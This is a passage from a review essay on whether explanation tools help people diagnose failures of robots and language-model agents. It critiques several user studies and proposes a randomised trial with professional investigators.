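| Effort | 38.1 | 61.0 | −22.9 (−37.7 to −7.8) |
| Confidence in the decision | 61.3 | 58.8 | +2.5 (−9.8 to +15.5) |
| Regret, in percentage points | 7.9 | 7.0 | +0.9 (−6.1 to +8.5) |

Perceived time pressure was 40.3% lower and effort 37.6% lower with the graph than with the other display, and 16 of the 18 participants chose the graph for their last task. Confidence and decision quality were about the same with both displays.

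Bauer and colleagues conclude that people reach the same decisions faster with the graph. Participants' ratings suggest that the work felt less demanding, but the researchers report no measured times. The evidence that the decisions were equally good is also fairly weak. The interval for regret is consistent with the graph leading to choices anywhere from 8.5 points worse than the videos to 6.1 points better. In the cooking task, none of the options made a significant difference to the robot's success rate, so that task could show little about who had chosen well.

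The graph would probably still be useful to someone who has to review hundreds of runs, but the study gives no reason to expect them to find causes that someone watching the videos would miss.

### Identifying causes and remedies

Das and Chernova asked participants directly what had gone wrong and how to fix it. Their software uses a scene graph to explain in one sentence why a robot could not pick something up. They recruited 93 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and excluded three who made no mistakes even without explanations. They divided the other 90 into six groups of 15.

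All participants began with 16 pictures of failed attempts and no explanations. They selected the possible causes and remedies, then did the same for 16 new pictures, this time with their group's type of explanation:

- One group still received no explanation.
- One received explanations from an earlier method, such as "credit card is occluded".
- Two received a list of everything the scene graph contained about the object.
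- Two received only the highest-ranked facts, for example that the card was underneath a newspaper.

For each of the last two types, one group's explanations came from the network's predictions and the other's from correct descriptions of the scene.

Across all failures, the ranked explanations helped people identify causes significantly more than the other types did. The full lists also contained the cause, but irrelevant facts made it hard to find. A context-window graph of an agent's run has the same weakness. When several obstacles blocked the robot at once, only the ranked explanations based on correct descriptions made a significant difference. The results for remedies were broadly similar, though people sometimes found choosing a remedy harder than recognising the cause.

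The older explanations made people worse at recognising failures caused by a property of the object, such as a vase's fragility. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a bad explanation can be worse than none. The method that generated the explanations could identify only a few spatial causes, so it could not give the right reason for these failures.

The success of the ranked explanations is less informative for investigators. Telling people that the card is under a newspaper practically gives them the answer, so the experiment shows that untrained people can use a correct diagnosis. Investigators normally need help reaching one.

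### Planted errors

In *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) came closer to an investigator's task by planting bad decisions for developers to find. Their tool, LangXRL, explains agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). It removes an object from what the agent observed and measures how the agent's action changes. It uses many such tests to build a graph of influences over time and write a sentence explaining the action, for example that a car braked to avoid a pedestrian who was moving right. Users can also edit what the agent observed and see how its behaviour changes.

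Seven developers used LangXRL and an older method that learns to produce text explanations from human-written examples. The researchers replaced the agent's decision at ten moments in a driving simulation and at ten in the combat game StarCraft II. The developers then reported any decision that looked abnormal.

In the driving simulation, practitioners found 61 of 70 planted decisions (87.1%) with LangXRL, compared with 66.2% with the older method. They also reported 33 decisions that the researchers had not planted. Other practitioners agreed that 27 of these were abnormal. The other six were false alarms, which the paper gives as a rate of 18.2% (six of 33), compared with 30.7% for the older method.

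The 20.9-point difference is large, but it is based on seven people, and Wu and colleagues report no significance test. They also do not report varying the order of the two methods. If everyone used the older method first, practice could explain part of the improvement. The 66.2% figure is odd because no whole number out of 70 gives it (46 would be 65.7% and 47 would be 67.1%). LangXRL also had an interactive display while the older method used plain text, so the improvement may not come entirely from better explanations.

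The planted decisions may also have been unusually easy to find. One developer said that StarCraft agents tend to hide when their health is low, so if the system highlights low health and the agent attacks, something must be wrong. This mismatch exists because the researchers, not the network, chose the attack. When a network makes its own bad decision, the explanation may fit the action, as the office agent's written reasoning fitted its delete call.

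In another test, the seven developers and seven end users each controlled one car or game character and worked alongside the agents. After using LangXRL, they reached their destination in 90.3% of drives, compared with 68.4% after using the older method. Their teams won 65.2% of the StarCraft games, compared with 51.5%. They may have done better because they could better predict what the agents would do, or because they had practised driving and playing.

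### Feeling that one understands

People can feel that they understand a robot better without giving better answers about it. In *Immersive Explainability*, De Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025) showed 24 people a robot navigating around furniture in virtual reality. The robot sensed obstacles with lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. One display outlined objects in white, with thicker outlines for objects that had more influence on the robot's speed according to a feature-attribution method. Another display showed the laser beams.

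Participants saw 12 scenes with the outlines, 12 with the beams, 12 with both and 12 with neither. In each, they watched the robot for a few seconds and then ranked five objects by their importance to its policy. The researchers compared each ranking with the correct one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average τ was 0.52 with the outlines and 0.42 without them. If no objects tied, people put about 76% of pairs in the right order with the outlines and 71% without them.

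The improvement is small given that the outlines showed the answer. The "correct" ranking came from the same feature-attribution scores as the outlines, so the experiment measured how well people could read the display and did not test whether the scores explained the robot's decisions well. The scoring method uses simple gradients, which can be misleading on their own.

The beams had no significant effect on the rankings. But when participants rated how well they could perceive, understand and predict the robot's processing, the average was 5.5 out of 7 with either the beams or the outlines alone, and 4.6 with neither. The beams may have taught people something the ranking task did not measure, such as which objects the robot could detect. Even so, de Heuvel and colleagues would have reached quite a different conclusion about the beams if they had used only the questionnaire. Neither display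 significantly changed how much people said they trusted the robot.

### Experts' experience of using the tools

Some of the most concrete examples come from experts who used tools in their own work. *A User Interface for Sense-making of the Reasoning Process* (Wang, Deigmoeller and colleagues, 2023) describes a display built for a simulated household robot that answers questions using a knowledge graph, a network of facts about everyday things. Five robotics experts used the display for three weeks and then gave interviews.

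One expert asked the robot where to find something to eat, and the answer included a fork. He followed the graph back from the fork, found a link between "fork" and "eat", and deleted it, and the robot stopped offering forks as food. Another expert asked the robot to move a key and found that the software then listed the key in two places. Three found functions that returned wrong results. They also complained that the graph became chaotic when it had many nodes, and they sometimes had to go back to the database to examine a problem in detail.

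The fork example worked well because the robot reasoned with the same graph that the expert saw. Deleting an edge immediately changed the robot's answer, which tested the suspected cause. Deleting an edge from a provenance graph would have no effect on a language model, because the model doesn't reason with that graph.

Before building LangXRL, Wu and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners who regularly used explanation tools. One worked on a self-driving vehicle that often crashed in roundabouts. The explanations suggested that the software was treating roundabouts as intersections and searching for traffic lights, so the team added a separate module for roundabouts. Another practitioner said that the explanations only repeated what the agent had done in the last few steps.

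These accounts make it plausible that such tools sometimes lead experts to a real fault. But we can't tell from them how often the tools misled people, or whether the experts would have found the same faults without the tools.

### Reports written from execution traces

For language-model agents, *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, from September 2026, presents a method that turns a long log into a structured report and a short narrative. A language model first divides the user's request into separate requirements. For every step and requirement, the software then answers three questions:

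1. Does the agent's next action treat the requirement as met?
2. Does anything the agent wrote support this?
3. Does anything from outside the agent, such as a tool result, support it?

Each "yes" needs a pointer to a log entry, and ordinary code rejects pointers to the wrong kind of entry. The three answers have eight possible combinations, four of which are mismatches. For example, if the agent goes ahead without any support, the report labels the requirement "ungrounded". Finally, a language model writes the narrative from the report, not from the original log.

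The researchers tested the method on agents that answer questions with tools such as web search. For each of 32 runs, a person built a reference report from the log. The software's reports reproduced 81.6% of the reference entries on average, compared with 6.1% when the same language model filled in the whole report at once. A single wrong detail made an entry count as an error, which helps explain the 6.1% figure.

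People then rated 89 narratives. They rated 97% of those from the full method positively overall, compared with 31% of those from a model that simply read the log and explained it. They judged 46% of the narratives from this simpler approach unfaithful to the log. All versions used the same lightweight model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and a stronger one might do better without the extra steps. The paper does not state how many people rated the narratives.

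The ratings are good evidence that the narratives describe the logs accurately. But the raters did not investigate anything, and an accurate description can fail to reveal the cause. In the office case, the agent's statement that archived rows are duplicates (e5) would probably count as support for the deletion, and the old note (e2) might count as outside support. The report could then label the deletion "fully grounded" even though the note was false. The method is not presented as a way to check whether the agent's information is correct.

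The researchers also had a language model rate the narratives. It rated 83% of the narratives written directly from the log positively overall, while people rated only 22% of them positively. This comparison covers 23 narratives, three fewer than the 31% figure above. Across all versions, the model agreed with people on only 11 of the 33 narratives they had rated negatively overall. Wijk's complaint that the AI analysts in the Hugging Face study were credulous seems to apply here too, and companies should not rely on a language model to decide whether an explanation is good enough.

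### Mock accidents with a data recorder

Accident investigators rarely work from recorded data alone. In their framework for robot accidents, Winfield and colleagues explain that aviation investigators combine flight data with documents and interviews with witnesses, pilots and maintenance engineers. RoboTIPS, a five-year British research project, staged robot accidents to develop a similar procedure around the ethical black box.

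*What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) sets out the plan for the first mock investigation, based on the fictional fall of an elderly woman with a care robot. An actor would play the woman in a furnished flat at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. A person with no robotics background would play a visiting neighbour, without knowing that there would be an accident. A real healthcare worker would play the paramedic. The neighbour and the paramedic would give written testimony, and the team would photograph the scene.

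A separate group with expertise in accident investigation, care robots and supported housing would then receive the testimony and the recorder's data. They would have one day to work out what had happened and why, while the researchers filmed them. Winkle and colleagues wanted to learn how much of the robot's conversation with the user the recorder needed to store, and what the first people on the scene expected of the robot.

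Webb, Dumitru and colleagues (2021) developed an online role-play interview for collecting witness testimony. In July 2022, RoboTIPS announced that it had staged a full mock investigation with five volunteers, two investigators and a Pepper humanoid robot running a fixed program. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a later simulated accident involving an exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the upper body. Volunteers acted as investigators, interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, and then compared their testimony with the recorder's data.

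These exercises show that investigators can use recorder data and witness accounts in one procedure, which is useful because each can supply facts that the other lacks. An exoskeleton's recorder could show which movement the controller commanded, but only the wearer could say whether the pain began before that movement. The neighbour could describe where the woman was lying, while the recorder could show whether the robot had detected her.

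The investigations do not show how much the recorder improved the conclusions, because the investigators had both its data and the testimony. A useful extension would give one team only the testimony, another only the recorder's data, and a third both. The organisers wrote the Pepper robot's program, so they could compare each team's conclusions with what the robot had done. This would still not test whether investigators can explain a neural network's decision, because the robot's program is fixed.

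### A trial with professional investigators

A randomised trial could settle much of this. The participants should be people who investigate failures for a living, such as incident responders at software companies, auditors, and safety investigators at airlines and hospitals. There are probably enough of them to recruit from. Winfield and colleagues point out that airlines and hospitals conduct hundreds or thousands of internal investigations a year, most of them much shorter than a national accident inquiry.

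Each participant would investigate failed runs of language-model agents with three displays:

| Display | What the participant receives |
|---|---|
| Flat log | The complete log, with a good search function |
| Graph | The same log and search function, plus a provenance graph and backward slices |
| Graph with network explanations | All of the above, plus context-removal scores and probe results for the important model calls |

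All participants should also have the same AI assistant, because investigators now use one for long logs. A graph that helps only people without an assistant would soon be of little use.

The researchers would prepare 24 cases, each with several hundred events and a planted cause. The causes should include false memories, misread tool results, text that the harness dropped and preferences trained into the model. They should keep a case only if removing the planted cause greatly reduces the failure rate in reruns. Xu and Gao found that superficial clues can reveal planted errors, so the researchers should also discard any case that a simple classifier can solve. They would have to decide in advance which answers count as correct, because even in the ten-event office case, e2, e5 and e6 are all defensible.

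In six of the 24 cases, the displays should be deliberately misleading. The graph might lack the most important edge, or an irrelevant passage might have the highest context-removal score. Participants should know that the tools can be wrong, but not in which cases. The comparison group would be the participants who received the flat log for the same cases.

The main outcome would be whether the participant named the true cause. Software would also record the time taken, with a limit of 45 minutes per case. For confidence, participants would give the probability *q* that their answer was right, and the researchers would calculate

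(*q* − *r*)²,

where *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is called the Brier score, and lower is better. Someone who is 90% sure and wrong scores 0.81, while someone who is 60% sure and wrong scores 0.36. A tool that makes people overconfident would increase the average.

The trial has two main comparisons: the graph against the flat log, and the graph plus network explanations against the graph alone. Because there are two, each should use a 2.5% significance level instead of the usual 5%. The number of investigations needed with each display can be calculated with the formula for the number of reruns in the office case, using 9.5 in place of 7.85, again for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The table assumes that every participant investigates six cases, two with each display.

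| Success rates to distinguish | Investigations per display | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 66.2% and 87.1%, as in the LangXRL study | 74 | 37 |
| 50% and 65% | 202 | 101 |
| 50% and 60% | 466 | 233 |

The first row is probably too optimistic, because small studies with striking results often exaggerate the effect. The second row is a sensible target, since an improvement of 15 points would justify building graphs after a serious incident. Recruiting 120 people would allow for losing about 15% of the data. It would also let the researchers use each of the six possible orders of the displays 20 times, and have ten people investigate every case with each display.

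The formula treats the investigations as independent, which is not quite true. Each participant uses all three displays, so differences in skill between participants should largely cancel out. But the trial will need more participants if the graph helps some people much more than others, or works only for certain kinds of cause. A pilot with about 20 people could provide better figures before the researchers commit to the full number.

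At 45 minutes per case, the full trial would take up to 540 hours of professionals' time, plus training. The trial could detect only large harms from misleading displays. The six misleading cases would produce 60 investigations per display, enough to detect a fall in the success rate from 50% to about 25%, but not to 40%.
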